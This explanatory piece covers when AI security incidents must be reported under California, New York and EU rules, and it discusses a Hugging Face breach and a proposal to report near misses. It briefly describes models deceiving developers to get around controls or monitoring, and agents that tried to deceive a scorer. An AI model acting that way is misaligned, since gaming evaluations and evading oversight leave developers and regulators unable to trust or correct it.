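Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. A near miss can count only under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

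A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later, OpenAI and METR published evidence that agents had tried to deceive the scorer. This evidence strengthens the case for reporting the breach, but Arnold and Llerena think the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. OpenAI now wants a stronger law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

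The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to report serious incidents involving their most capable models to the EU's AI Office. The deadline for a first report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach can count even if nobody is hurt. Developers do not have to report near misses separately, but a report on a serious incident should include data on any related near misses.

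The code would apply more easily to GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach than to the research model's part, because the EU's rules cover models that developers put on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices for models that these rules cover.

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report an event if it would change what governments or the public understand about the risks, even if nobody has been harmed. A broad reporting duty would produce many reports of little value and could discourage companies from looking for problems. They want more detailed reports than current state laws require, but would limit the burden by protecting companies' confidential information and allowing more time for less urgent reports. If California's 15-day deadline had covered near misses, OpenAI's report on what its staff saw in late May would have been due about a month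 before the breach.
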